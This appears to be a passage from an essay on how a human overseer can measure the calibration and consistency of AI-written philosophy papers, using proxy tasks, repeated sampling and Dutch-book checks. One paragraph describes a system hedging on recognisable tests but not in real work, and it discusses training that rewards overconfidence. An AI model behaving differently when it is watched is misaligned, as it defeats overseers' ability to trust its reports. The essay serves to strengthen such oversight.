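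The overseer should ask for confidence in a new conversation and paste in the claim, with any definitions it needs, as text from elsewhere, because models tend to be more confident in answers presented as their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* gave six open-weight models identical answers to multiple-choice questions, sometimes as the model's own reply and sometimes as part of the user's message. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, depending on how the researchers asked. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, by 8 to 22 points. If the models had been flattering the user, they would have been more confident in the answers from the user's message. Presenting the claim as text from elsewhere reduces overconfidence but doesn't remove it, since even for answers in the user's message, the models' average confidence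 in four mutually exclusive options summed to between 135% and 243%. The study covered only objective questions, so the size of the bias in philosophy is unknown.

She should also ask several times in different words. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that Llama 2's chat version was more sensitive to rephrasing than the version before human-feedback training. If five phrasings give 90%, 92%, 70%, 88% and 95%, she records the average of 87% and checks how the wording that produced 70% differed from the others.

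Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, compared 24 methods that need only a model's outputs. None was best everywhere, but methods that made the model compare possible answers generally did well. One method they review asks the model for several answers plus "none of the above", with probabilities that sum to 100%, so the model can't give 90% to each. For Newcomb's problem, the options could be one-boxing, two-boxing and "neither is right in general".

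### Token probabilities and repeated answers

Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assign a probability to each possible next token. The usual score for a whole answer is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. An answer whose three tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 scores the cube root of 0.36, or about 0.71. This score partly reflects wording, since a token may have a low probability only because another word would have done just as well. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by asking the model whether a given answer was true and using the probability it assigned to the token "true". But users of many commercial models can't see these probabilities.

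An overseer can always estimate a model's confidence in a claim by sampling repeated answers. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) generated 20 more responses to each question and had a judge model check whether each one supported the original claim. A response scores 0 if it supports the claim, 0.5 if it is unclear and 1 if it doesn't support it. The confidence is one minus the average score. If 12 responses support the claim, four are unclear and four don't support it, the confidence is 1 − 6/20 = 70%.

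Long arguments need a different procedure, because a new attempt may take another route. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) kept the text up to a given step, generated ten continuations and counted how many were consistent with the original step. This measures whether the model would repeat the step given everything before it, so all the later steps may look stable even if an early premise is false.

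Agreement among a model's answers is also weak evidence that they are true when the model makes the same mistake every time. Li, He and colleagues call such answers "stably wrong" in *From Sampling to Cognition*, and found them among Llama-3-8B's answers to trivia questions. In conceptual work, a model whose training favours one-boxing in Newcomb's problem may defend it 20 times out of 20. Only an outside source, such as an independent model or a person, could then reveal the disagreement.

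However, asking a model the same question repeatedly can reveal doubt that isn't reflected in its stated confidence. Li and colleagues picked out questions that a model always got wrong, with widely varying answers. Its stated confidence on these still averaged 9.3 out of 10, compared with 9.9 on questions it always got right, so an overseer relying on it would have had no warning.

The methods often disagree about the same text. Gani and colleagues measured how decisively reasoning traces were worded and compared this with three estimates of the model's confidence. Across whole traces, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the estimate from token probabilities but only 0.10 with the estimate from repeated sampling. The model may have no single inner confidence for the prose to match, so the overseer should record which method produced each figure.

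### What training on human preferences does

Companies usually train a chat model in two stages, first on example replies and then to produce replies that people prefer. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) gives the standard objective for the second stage, which is to maximise expected reward minus β times a penalty for departing from the starting model. The model that maximises this objective multiplies the starting model's odds between two answers by e^(d/β), where d is the first answer's reward minus the second's. Suppose the starting model gives the first answer a probability of 60% and the second 40%, and d/β = 2. The odds rise from 1.5 to about 11, so the first answer's probability rises to 92%. If raters preferred that answer for its style, the model has become more confident in it without any new evidence that it is correct.

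*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* found that, across six open-weight models, the whole post-training process raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average but raised calibration error, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, by 13.1 points. The paper also cites evidence that the reward models used in training tend to favour confident answers whether or not they are correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks also encourage confident answers, because they give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model always does at least as well by guessing.

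The damage varies, so the overseer has to test the particular model she is using. In *MetaFaith*, given the right instructions, chat models matched their wording to their confidence better than the base models did. Claude Opus 4.6's good calibration on ConfidenceBench also suggests that training doesn't always make stated probabilities unreliable.

### Five premises at 90%

Suppose the model assigns 90% confidence to each of the five premises in the table. The argument succeeds only if all five are true. The deductive step is valid, so it adds no doubt. If the premises are independent, the probability that all five are true is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

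The premises may not be independent, but their dependence can change the figure only within limits. If they are all false in exactly the same circumstances, all five hold 90% of the time. If no two are ever false together, each rules out a separate 10% of the possibilities, and all five hold 50% of the time. In general, for premises with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

max(0, 1 − Σ(1 − pᵢ)) ≤ P(all true) ≤ the smallest pᵢ.

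The content of the premises helps locate the joint probability within this range. Both empirical premises may rest on the same tool for reading the model's internal representations. If the tool is faulty, both are likely to be false, and this shared dependence raises the joint probability. But a broad definition of deception makes it more likely that the report was deceptive and less likely that deception is always wrong, which lowers the joint probability.

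If the paper states 95% confidence that its argument succeeds, it is overconfident, because the model's own figures allow at most 90% under any form of dependence. The overseer can show this without an answer key.

She can't say the same of the conclusion. Developers might have good reason to train models not to make false reports simply because such reports waste users' time, even if they aren't deception. If the argument succeeds with probability 0.59 and the conclusion has probability r when it fails, the conclusion's total probability is

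0.59 + 0.41r.

With r at 50%, this comes to about 80%. A probability of 95% requires r to be about 88%, so the model would have to consider the conclusion very likely even if this argument failed. That may be reasonable, but then the paper's argument does little to support its conclusion, and the overseer should ask what else supports it. Because the argument is valid, the conclusion must be at least as likely as all five premises being true together, and a figure below 50% would contradict the model's other answers.

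### Where the list of claims misleads

In this example, the prose sounds nearly certain of each of the four stated premises, but the model gives each only 90% when asked. Such gaps are common. Liu and colleagues tested 16 models on ten datasets and found that, without special instructions, the models often wrote almost as decisively as possible even when their repeated answers varied widely. Asking them to express uncertainty helped only somewhat. The overseer should record both the confidence the wording conveys and the number the model gives, because the wording determines what readers will believe, while the number is better evidence of the model's own judgement.

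More cautious prose may not reflect a model's confidence more accurately. Gani and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version trained on long reasoning examples. On graduate-level science questions, the trained version expressed more hesitation and self-doubt, and the decisiveness of its wording fell from 0.80 to 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet the confidence estimated from its internal states rose from 0.84 to 0.89. A paper can likewise include many caveats without lowering any probability. If it includes the caveat that its definition of deception "may not capture every case", the overseer can ask the model for the probability that the definition is right, once with the caveat in view and once without. If the figure stays at 90%, either the model had already allowed for the problem or the caveat expresses no real doubt. Asking what the remaining 10% consists of should show which.

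Vague claims may never reach the list. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, built a system called Claimify that extracts a claim only when it is highly confident of the intended meaning. That is sensible for fact-checking, but it would reward a philosophy paper for obscurity. For example, it might leave out "Deception of this kind poses deep challenges for oversight", which readers may remember as the main finding. The overseer should record how much of the sample produced no testable claim, and ask the model to restate the important vague sentences in a form that could be wrong.

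The selection of claims can also change how overconfident a paper appears. Suppose a paper makes four disputed claims with 90% confidence and 16 routine claims with 100% confidence. Two of the disputed claims and all of the routine ones are right. The paper is overconfident by 40 points on the disputed claims, but by only eight points over all 20, because its average confidence is 98% and 90% of the claims are right. To avoid this, the overseer can weight claims by how much the paper depends on them, much as Cooper and colleagues had experts rate how central a critique's target was to the original text.

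How finely the overseer splits the claims also matters, particularly if the model gives every claim 90%. Splitting each of the five premises in two would then lower the probability that the argument succeeds from 59% to 35%, assuming independence, though the argument is the same. If 90% is right for a premise with two independent, equally likely parts, each part should get about 95%. The overseer should therefore ask for the model's confidence in the whole premise as well as in its parts. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) notes that finer splitting isn't always better for checking claims either, and *CREDENCE* (2026) reports earlier work in which the best level of detail depended on the checker.

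Small errors in splitting may matter much less. *VetScore* (2026) describes a manual check of 120 passages from answers to veterinary questions. The researchers found problems in 9% of the passages, mostly minor, the most common being a slight shift of meaning. Correcting them changed the scores by only 0.006 on average over the whole set. In philosophy, however, a slight shift of meaning can turn a defensible premise into a false one, so the overseer should check the wording of the central premises herself.

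## Measuring calibration on questions with known answers

An overseer can't score the claims in an AI-generated conceptual paper, but she can score the system that wrote it on questions whose answers she knows. Researchers call these proxy tasks. She measures the system's calibration on them, then argues that its calibration on conceptual questions is similar. The measurement takes more questions than one might expect, and supporting the argument is much harder than taking the measurement.

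*Blind Spots* (2026), which compares small and large models on tasks in a computer terminal, measures overconfidence in a simple way. For each task, the researchers showed a model only the instructions and asked five times how likely it was to succeed. They subtracted the model's actual success rate over repeated attempts from its average estimate, then averaged the differences over all tasks. For conceptual research, the overseer should ask about the proxy answers exactly as she asks about the paper's claims, because a model is more confident in an answer when it is presented as the model's own.

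### Four kinds of proxy task

Some questions in decision theory have objective answers. A question might describe an agent playing a game against an exact copy of itself and ask which outcomes are possible if the two always choose alike. DTBench, one component of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, includes 407 questions of this sort, on which Claude Fable 5 scored 98%. The decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of them, and Cooper and colleagues report that Emery Cooper, another expert in the field, independently validated every one. According to Epoch AI, random guessing would score 40%, and the benchmark's creators believe that the highest attainable score is at or close to 100%.

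DTBench's subject matter is about as close to philosophy as a proxy with an answer key can get. But a second expert could validate the answers only because they follow from the description of each case. The benchmark also includes 130 unscored questions about attitudes, which have no answer key and look much more like conceptual research.

Research finished after a model's training is another kind of proxy, since the model can't have read the results. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) turned 4,760 scientific advances into forecasting questions. One was whether anyone would show by December 2025 that a certain type of drug strengthens the pain relief of morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening their effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 answered no because so specific a finding was unlikely,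 but researchers did show it. On advances after its training cutoff, GPT-5.4 picked the right mechanism from four options 79% of the time but correctly predicted whether an advance would happen only 49% of the time. Answering "no" to everything would have scored 57%. Wu and colleagues also found substantial overconfidence across the six models they tested. An overseer should therefore be wary of treating a plausible account of how something works as evidence that it works.

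Even a specialised system may deserve only modest confidence. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a system that predicted which of two AI research ideas would perform better in experiments. On language-processing research, it was right 64.4% of the time and beat human experts by a large margin. If it had stated 90% confidence on every pair, it would have been overconfident by about 26 points, despite outperforming the experts.

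A third option is a task that an expert can check but the overseer can't. Suppose an overseer who knows no physics reads 50 derivations by an AI system. Her confidence in them averages 90%, and the system's stated confidence averages 75%. A physicist then finds that 35 of them, or 70%, are right. The system was overconfident by five points, but reading its work left her overconfident by 20. Unlike the other proxies, this tests her judgement as well as the system's. Texts with planted errors can serve the same purpose. However, she needs a subject in which the system still makes mistakes, and the best models now make very few on physics calculations of this kind.

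The last kind of proxy, predicting experimental results, has produced the most evidence on calibration. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) had 15 models predict the results of 405 experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. The models were right 14% to 26% of the time, about as often as human experts (around 20%). But the experts could better tell which results they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on questions they rated impossible to answer without doing the experiment to about 80% on those they rated most feasible. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever confidence they stated, but it rose with the experts' feasibility ratings, so those ratings were a better guide to a model's reliability than the model's own confidence.

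The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones do somewhat better at making predictions about their own research. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six models seven recent papers on language processing and had them propose small follow-up experiments. For each experiment, the model set a threshold in advance and stated the probability that the result would pass it. Separate AI agents then ran the experiments. Over 415 proposals, the forecasts had a Brier score of 0.192, better than the 0.240 for always forecasting the average pass rate from the other papers. Four models, including GPT-6 Astra, were overconfident, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 were underconfident. When a fresh copy of each model saw only the paper and the plans, its forecasts were about as accurate as those of the copy that had designed the experiments.

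In biology, models can be poorly calibrated even when they distinguish true hypotheses from false ones. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models evidence from related experiments and asked how likely a hypothesis was to be true. Given one true and one false hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 would rank the true one higher about 75% of the time. But neither Opus 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol had a Brier score significantly better than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, largely because their probabilities were too low.

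Igoe and colleagues call this underconfidence, but the label depends on the claim's wording. A model that gives hypotheses a 20% chance when 40% of them are true is underconfident in the hypotheses and overconfident in their negations, both by 20 points. The overseer should therefore score the claims that the system itself asserts, in the system's own wording.

### How many questions it takes

Suppose a system answers 100 proxy questions with 90% confidence in each and gets 82 right, so that its measured overconfidence is eight points. A perfectly calibrated system would also miss 90% by a little on most sets of 100 questions. The standard error, which measures the typical size of this chance variation, is

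√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.9 × 0.1/100) = 0.03,

or three points. The gap is 8/3 ≈ 2.7 standard errors. A calibrated system would get 82 or fewer right only about once in a hundred such tests, so chance is a poor explanation.

With 25 questions answered at 90% confidence, the standard error of the measured accuracy is six points, so a gap of eight points between confidence and accuracy is only 1.3 standard errors. A calibrated system would get 20 or fewer right, a gap of at least ten points, about one time in ten.

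The number of questions at which a gap of size g equals two standard errors is

n = 4p(1 − p)/g².

For claims at 90%, that comes to 56 questions for a gap of eight points, 144 for five points and 900 for two points. These figures are too low for planning a test, because a system whose true gap is five points will show a smaller one in about half of all samples. The overseer needs roughly twice as many questions to be fairly sure of detecting the gap.

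This is why we can learn so little from DTBench about Claude Fable 5's overconfidence. A score of 98% on 407 questions means about eight errors, so even if Fable 5 had claimed certainty on every question, it would have been overconfident by only two points. If it had instead stated 99% confidence on average, it would have expected about four errors. But eight errors are consistent with a true error rate anywhere from about 0.9% to 3.9%, so Fable 5 might be well calibrated, or it might be wrong nearly four times as often as its stated confidence implied. The test would also show almost nothing about claims held at 60% or 70% confidence, because a system that gets 98% right should have few of those.

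*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) describes the same problem in mathematics. Small samples from easy question sets were mostly confident right answers, which made overconfidence hard to estimate, while harder sets revealed confident errors with fewer examples. Adding easy questions doesn't help, because they dilute the average as routine claims do in a paper. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) therefore calculates calibration separately for each domain and averages the results.

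### Claims that share a premise

The calculations so far assume that each answer is right or wrong independently of the others, which is seldom true of claims from research papers. Suppose the 100 claims come in 20 groups of five, with each group resting on a single premise. If 15 of the 18 errors come from three groups whose premise was false, the system has made closer to six independent mistakes than 18.

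The usual correction multiplies the standard error by

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same group. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the factor is √3, so the standard error rises from three points to 5.2 and the gap of eight shrinks to 1.5 standard errors. If the claims in each group always stand or fall together, ρ is 1 and the 100 claims provide as much information as 20.

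An overseer rarely knows ρ, but she can resample whole groups instead. She draws 20 groups at random, allowing repeats, calculates the overconfidence, and does this a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results gives a range for the true figure. *Blind Spots* resamples whole tasks, so that repeated attempts at one task don't count as independent. Kanke similarly calculated uncertainty over the seven papers rather than the 415 experiments. This was necessary because, for one paper, all eight runs of the four larger models began with essentially the same check of the paper's correctness argument, so the eight forecasts of its result gave little more information than one.

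Seven papers is still a very small sample, and the choice of papers can matter more than the choice of model. The LessWrong post *can frontier models autocomplete safety research* describes a test in which models were shown an alignment paper's main claim and asked to propose its remaining experiments. Together, the models recovered all eight hidden experiments for one paper but only two of seven for another. Results varied more between the four papers than between the models, so an overseer who used only one paper would have learned more about that paper than about the models.

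### From the proxy to the target

Suppose a system is overconfident by five points on decision theory, physics and biology. The overseer would like to infer that it is also overconfident by about five points when it says that a certain definition of deception is correct. To confirm this, she would have to grade its claims about deception, no matter how much proxy data she had, and if she could grade them she wouldn't need a proxy.

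One reply is that a good enough theory of why models are overconfident would predict where else they will be. The best candidate is the hard–easy effect, the tendency of people and models to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Michael and colleagues asked models to guess the age at which a person would die and to give the probability that the guess was within a given number of years of the actual age. They compared these answers with the true probabilities from official life tables. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability averaged 9.6%. On the easy versions, which allowed a wider margin, the models tended to be underconfident.

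A simple explanation is that confidence responds too weakly to difficulty. Suppose confidence falls by only half a point for every point that accuracy falls. A system that is calibrated on questions where it gets 90% right will then state 70% confidence on questions where it gets 50% right. Kanke's results fit this pattern. The experiments of the four overconfident models passed least often, between 20% and 38% of the time, while those of the two underconfident models passed 48% and 55% of the time. The apparent differences in the models' tendency toward overconfidence may therefore be partly due to how demanding their tests were.

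On this theory, good calibration on DTBench is only weak evidence of good calibration in philosophy, where the questions are probably much harder for the same system. But the effect varies between models. In Michael and colleagues' test, overconfidence rose with difficulty about four times as steeply in chat models as in models trained to reason at length. To apply the theory to a conceptual question, the overseer also needs to know how often the system gets such questions right, which she can't observe.

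She can at least test how well calibration carries over between subjects where she can grade the answers in both. Igoe and colleagues trained a model to judge biological hypotheses in two fields and tested it in a third. Its probabilities remained well calibrated there, but it lost much of its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, a correction learned on easy mathematics problems improved calibration on hard ones, but one learned on hard problems generally made calibration worse on easy ones. *Zuse* (2026) found that a model for European languages had similar miscalibration across languages, but was overconfident on quiz questions and underconfident on grammar, so a new kind of task needed its own calibration check.

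An overseer can turn such tests into a margin of error. Suppose a system's overconfidence on four proxies is −4, 3, 8 and 13 points, an average of five. She hides each figure in turn and predicts it from the average of the other three. The predictions miss by about 12, 3, 4 and 11 points, or 7 on average. She should then estimate the system's overconfidence on the conceptual question as five points, give or take at least seven, and more if that question resembles the proxies less than they resemble each other.

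Another approach is to order proxies by how hard they are to check and see whether overconfidence grows with that difficulty. DTBench would be among the easiest to check, since an expert can work out the answers. Experimental predictions are harder because someone has to run the experiment. Among the hardest are questions on which the only available standard is agreement among experts. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs before revising their scores, and the benchmark keeps only the preferences they were highly confident in. Claude Fable 5, which scored 98% on DTBench, agreed with them on 60% of the 92 proposal pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

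These figures measure accuracy, and a system could be perfectly calibrated on both tests if it stated 98% confidence on one and 60% on the other. If it stated 85% on the research proposals, it would be overconfident by 25 points, far outside the test's margin of error of about ten points. An overseer who found gaps of zero, ten and 25 points as answers became harder to check would have good reason to expect a large gap on questions that nobody can check.

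However, the trend could have other causes, because proxies that are harder to check also tend to be harder to answer and to cover different subjects. A flat trend would be even less informative, because every proxy has answers that somebody could grade, and companies can train models on tasks like it. If Greenblatt is right about what training rewards when graders can't tell good work from bad, models could be well calibrated on every proxy and still be overconfident in philosophy. Overconfidence on the proxies is therefore a fairly strong reason to discount a system's conceptual claims, but good calibration is a much weaker reason to accept them.

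### Leaks, bad keys and recognisable tests

A proxy can also mismeasure calibration on its own questions. If some of the answers were in a system's training data, the system will look better calibrated than it is. Suppose it states 90% confidence on each of 100 questions and would normally get 75% right, but it has already seen 40 of the answers. It gets those 40 right and 45 of the other 60, for a total of 85, so its measured overconfidence falls from 15 points to 5.

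*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) contains a likely example. On the 414 forecasting questions that the study classes as clean, three models had Brier scores between 0.21 and 0.25, far worse than the 0.10 scored by human forecasters on the website Metaculus. The scores for the full set of 568 imply that on the remaining 154 questions all three models scored below 0.03 and beat the human forecasters, who scored about 0.04. We would expect this reversal if the models already knew what had happened.

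Sehwag and colleagues guarded against leaks by using experiments published after March 2025 and turning off web search. When a system needs to search, *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) restricts it to material published before the forecast date. That date must also come after the model's training cutoff, because restricting search doesn't remove what the model has already learned. *SocietyBench* (2026) replaces names and shifts dates so that a model cannot recognise the real events behind the questions.

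Asking a model whether it recognises a paper is unreliable. In the LessWrong test, Claude Haiku 4.5 reported recognising a paper that came out after the model's release. The researchers then asked models to name each paper's authors, but the names they got right were mostly common surnames or belonged to a team known for an earlier paper. A commenter proposed the better check of asking for details of the findings and comparing the answers with guesses from a model too old to have read the paper.

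Wrong answer keys, by contrast, make a system look more overconfident than it is, as the physics problems in TheoPhysEval showed. Wu and colleagues had people check a sample of their questions, and about 14% of the multiple-choice questions that an automated checker had approved were unsound. A perfect forecaster could lose up to 14 percentage points on such a set. On DTBench, two wrong keys would account for a quarter of Fable 5's errors. The overseer should have an expert recheck the questions the system got wrong and a sample of those it got right, because rechecking the errors alone can only raise the score.

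A system may also behave differently when it can tell that it is taking a test. A list of multiple-choice questions with a request for probabilities is easy to distinguish from an assignment to write a paper, and a system could hedge carefully on the questions but not in the paper. The overseer can test for this by giving the system an ordinary research assignment that includes questions with known answers, then extracting its claims and confidences as she would from any other paper. If the system is overconfident by three points on the bare questions and by 12 on the same questions within a paper, the 12-point figure is more relevant to judging its research.

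## Testing whether a model's probabilities contradict each other

A consistency check tests whether a model's answers to logically related questions can all be right at once. Unlike a proxy task, it uses the conceptual claims themselves.

Oesterheld gives an example involving evidential decision theory (EDT), which recommends whichever act would be the best news about the outcome. In Newcomb's problem, EDT recommends one-boxing, or taking only the closed box. A model should therefore be at least as confident that one-boxing is right as it is that EDT is correct. If it gives EDT 60% and one-boxing 45%, at least one of the figures must be wrong, and the overseer can see this without taking a side on Newcomb's problem.

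### Building a set of related questions

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, developed a procedure for predictions about future events, whose answers are also unavailable when the forecaster makes them. They take a claim and generate questions that are logically related to it, verify that the relation holds, ask the model each question separately, and score how far the answers break the rule. They used ten rules. Here are six of them, with conceptual examples:

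| Rule | What must hold | Answers that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | EDT is correct: 70%. EDT is not correct: 50%. |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(B) if A and B mean the same | One should take only the closed box: 65%. One should leave the open box behind: 50%. |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | EDT is correct: 60%. One-boxing is right: 45%. |
| Conjunction | P(A) + P(B) − 1 ≤ P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B) | A definition of deception is right: 60%. It is right and it excludes jokes: 70%. |
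| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | The definition is right: 60%. The argument works if it is: 80%. Both: 65%, instead of 48%. |
| Total probability | P(B) = P(A) × P(B given A) + P(not A) × P(B given not A) | EDT is correct: 40%. One-boxing is right if EDT is correct: 100%; if not: 25%. One-boxing is right: 70%, instead of 55%. |

Verifying the logical relation between two claims takes particular care in philosophy. In Newcomb's problem, if the predictor is right with probability p, an agent who takes only the closed box can expect 1,000,000p dollars, and one who takes both can expect 1,000,000(1 − p) + 1,000. Evidential decision theory (EDT) therefore recommends one-boxing only when p is above 50.05%. If the question doesn't include the predictor's reliability, a model can accept EDT and reject one-boxing without contradicting itself.

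AI systems can write the related questions, and another model can filter them. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) did this for forecasting questions. The judge model rejected only one of 1,581 negations, but it rejected 35 of 404 sets of options that were supposed to cover every possibility without overlapping. The researchers then read 50 approved examples of each kind and found no errors. The error rate could still be as high as 5.8%, because at that rate a sample of 50 would contain no errors about one time in twenty. If 5% of the relations between questions are wrong and a model breaks 10% of the checks, as many as half of its apparent contradictions may be mistakes in the checks.

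The largest collection of constraints for conceptual questions is ACCoRD, one of the three benchmarks in the Conceptual Reasoning Index of Cooper and colleagues. It contains close to 14,000 constraints of 18 types, all written by models and filtered by an automated pipeline. The researchers checked and approved 567 by hand, and only those count towards the index. An overseer testing a single paper needs far fewer and can check them all herself. Some ACCoRD questions are about preferences instead of probabilities. A model that ranks theory A above B, B above C, and C above A contradicts itself even if there is no fact about which theory is correct.

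The overseer must ask each question in a new conversation, because a model that can see its other answers can make them add up. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models how likely a stock's return was to fall in various ranges. When GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, saw all 14 questions together, its contradictions almost disappeared. Consistent answers to a joint prompt are therefore weak evidence that the model's figures would be consistent across separate parts of a paper. The overseer should also keep the text around the question the same. When the researchers added irrelevant remarks to the prompt, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way", most of them made the contradictions worse, in some cases about tenfold.

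She should also ask how likely the claim is to be true, not how likely the argument for it is to survive criticism.

Some differences between answers are only random variation. Suppose the overseer asks two paraphrases of a question 20 times each and gets averages of 70% and 64%, with individual answers varying by a standard deviation of 20 points. The squared difference between the averages, 0.0036, overstates the real inconsistency, because averages of 20 answers would differ somewhat even if the two wordings had the same effect. Oesterheld corrects for this by subtracting

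(Var(X) + Var(Y))/n,

where X and Y are the individual answers to the two wordings and n is the number of answers to each. Here that is (0.04 + 0.04)/20 = 0.004, which leaves slightly less than zero, so the answers provide no evidence of inconsistency. With 200 answers to each wording, the correction would be only 0.0004, and the remaining 0.0032 would correspond to a real gap of nearly six points.

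### What a contradiction proves

Suppose a model gives evidential decision theory a 70% chance of being right and its negation 50%. Exactly one of the two claims is right, so the model's average confidence should be 50%, but it is 60%. The overseer can therefore calculate that the model is overconfident by ten percentage points on this pair without knowing which claim is right. Two AI debaters that each put their own chance of winning at 60% are overconfident in the same way.

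Lowering both figures by ten points, to 60% and 40%, reduces the total squared error by 0.02 whichever claim is true. If EDT is correct, the total falls from 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34 to 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. If EDT is not correct, it falls from 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.74 to 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72.

To prove this in general, let the model give a claim probability a and its negation probability b, with a + b = 1 + e, and lower both figures by e/2. If the claim is true, the two errors were 1 − a and b, and they become 1 − a + e/2 and b − e/2. The total squared error falls by

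(1 − a)² + b² − (1 − a + e/2)² − (b − e/2)² = e(a + b − 1) − e²/2 = e²/2.

If the claim is false, a and b swap places in the calculation. The gain depends only on their sum, so it is again half the square of the excess. If a and b add up to less than 1, e is negative and both figures rise, but the formula for the gain is the same.

The guarantee applies to the combined error of the two answers, not to each answer separately. If EDT is correct, moving its probability from 70% to 60% raises the squared error on that answer from 0.09 to 0.16. The total improves only because the error on the negation falls from 0.25 to 0.16. An overseer who wants a single probability for EDT has 70% from one answer and 50% implied by the other, and she can't tell from the contradiction which is better. She does know that at least one of them is off by at least ten points, because they are twenty points apart.

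Checking claims in pairs can miss a contradiction. Suppose a model gives 40% to each of three claims: that one-boxing is right in every version of Newcomb's problem, that two-boxing is right in every version, and that the answer depends on the version. At most one of these can be true, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%. Any two add up to 80%, but all three add up to 120%. Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities of any size is consistent if and only if nobody could guarantee a profit by betting at the corresponding odds. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book. Andrews and Sarkar use this theorem to search all the answers at once for the largest profit that a bettor with a limited stake could guarantee.

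### Measuring the size of a contradiction

Half the square of the excess over 100% gives the same score to any two answers that add up to 110%, but a ten-point gap matters more when the probabilities are near 0% or 100%. An 11% chance is eleven times as large as a 1% chance, while a 60% chance is only 1.2 times as large as a 50% chance. Paleka and colleagues therefore use a measure based on logarithms.

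They treat the model's probabilities as prices in a betting market. A trader who moves the price of a claim from p₀ to p₁ earns log p₁ − log p₀ if the claim is true and log(1 − p₁) − log(1 − p₀) if it is false. When the prices contradict each other, she can choose new ones that earn a profit in every possible case. The arbitrage metric is the largest profit she can guarantee. For a claim at a and its negation at b, it equals

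−2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

The answer about the negation implies a probability of 1 − b for the claim, so the formula in effect compares a with 1 − b. When they are equal, the two square roots add up to 1 and the profit is zero.

For a claim at 0.5 and its negation at 0.6, the square roots are √0.20 ≈ 0.447 and √0.30 ≈ 0.548. They add up to about 0.995, so the metric is about 0.01. To earn this profit, the trader moves the prices to about 0.45 and 0.55. If the claim is true, she loses 0.106 on the first price and gains 0.117 on the second. If it is false, she gains 0.096 and loses 0.086. Her net profit is about 0.01 in both cases.

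Paleka and colleagues count a profit of 0.01 or more as a failed check. The answers of 70% for EDT and 50% for its negation give a profit of about 0.043, well above that threshold. The pairs 89% and 1%, and 50% and 60%, are both ten points away from a total of 100%, but the first gives a profit of about 0.057, more than five times as much as the second.

### Whether consistent models are more accurate

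These results prove that contradictory answers contain errors, but they don't show that a model with few contradictions makes few errors. Researchers can test this with forecasts, because they can measure consistency immediately and accuracy once the outcomes are known.

Paleka and colleagues tested models from 2024 on two sets of questions, one from prediction websites and one built from news articles. A model's average arbitrage score across all ten rules correlated with its Brier score at 0.62 on the first set and 0.49 on the second, so models with fewer contradictions tended to make better forecasts. The models' error rates on a standard test of general knowledge had lower correlations with their Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38.

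Some rules were much more informative than others. The correlations were 0.92 and 0.71 for the conditional rule, but 0.60 and −0.36 for the negation rule, so on the news questions the models that broke the negation rule more tended to forecast slightly better. An overseer with time for only a few checks should probably choose conditional ones. They also suit conceptual papers, whose conclusions usually depend on chains of premises.

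Andrews and Sarkar found a closer relation between consistency and accuracy in newer models. They ranked 15 models on each measure, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.91. However, the training data of several models may have included some of the stock returns, which could have inflated their accuracy.

Comparing models can't establish a causal link between consistency and accuracy, because greater capability may improve both. An overseer also usually has only one model's paper and wants to know which of its claims to doubt. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) provides evidence on this by comparing answers within each of seven current models.

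Potash's questions require a model to infer something hidden. For example, a model reads reports about whether a textile plant will close, along with the track records of the sources. It must estimate the chance that one source is careful, then the chance of closure if that source is careful and if it is careless. In one case the correct figures are 25.8%, 11.4% and 37.4%, so the overall chance of closure is

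0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 ≈ 0.307.

In a separate conversation, the model estimates the chance of closure directly. In every model, direct estimates that differed more from the calculated ones tended to have larger errors, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. Answers with large gaps between the two estimates were on average two to five times as far from the truth, in log-odds, as answers with small gaps. Part of this is inevitable, since two estimates of the same probability can't both be close to the truth if they are far apart. But an overseer can still use contradictions to decide which claims to examine first.

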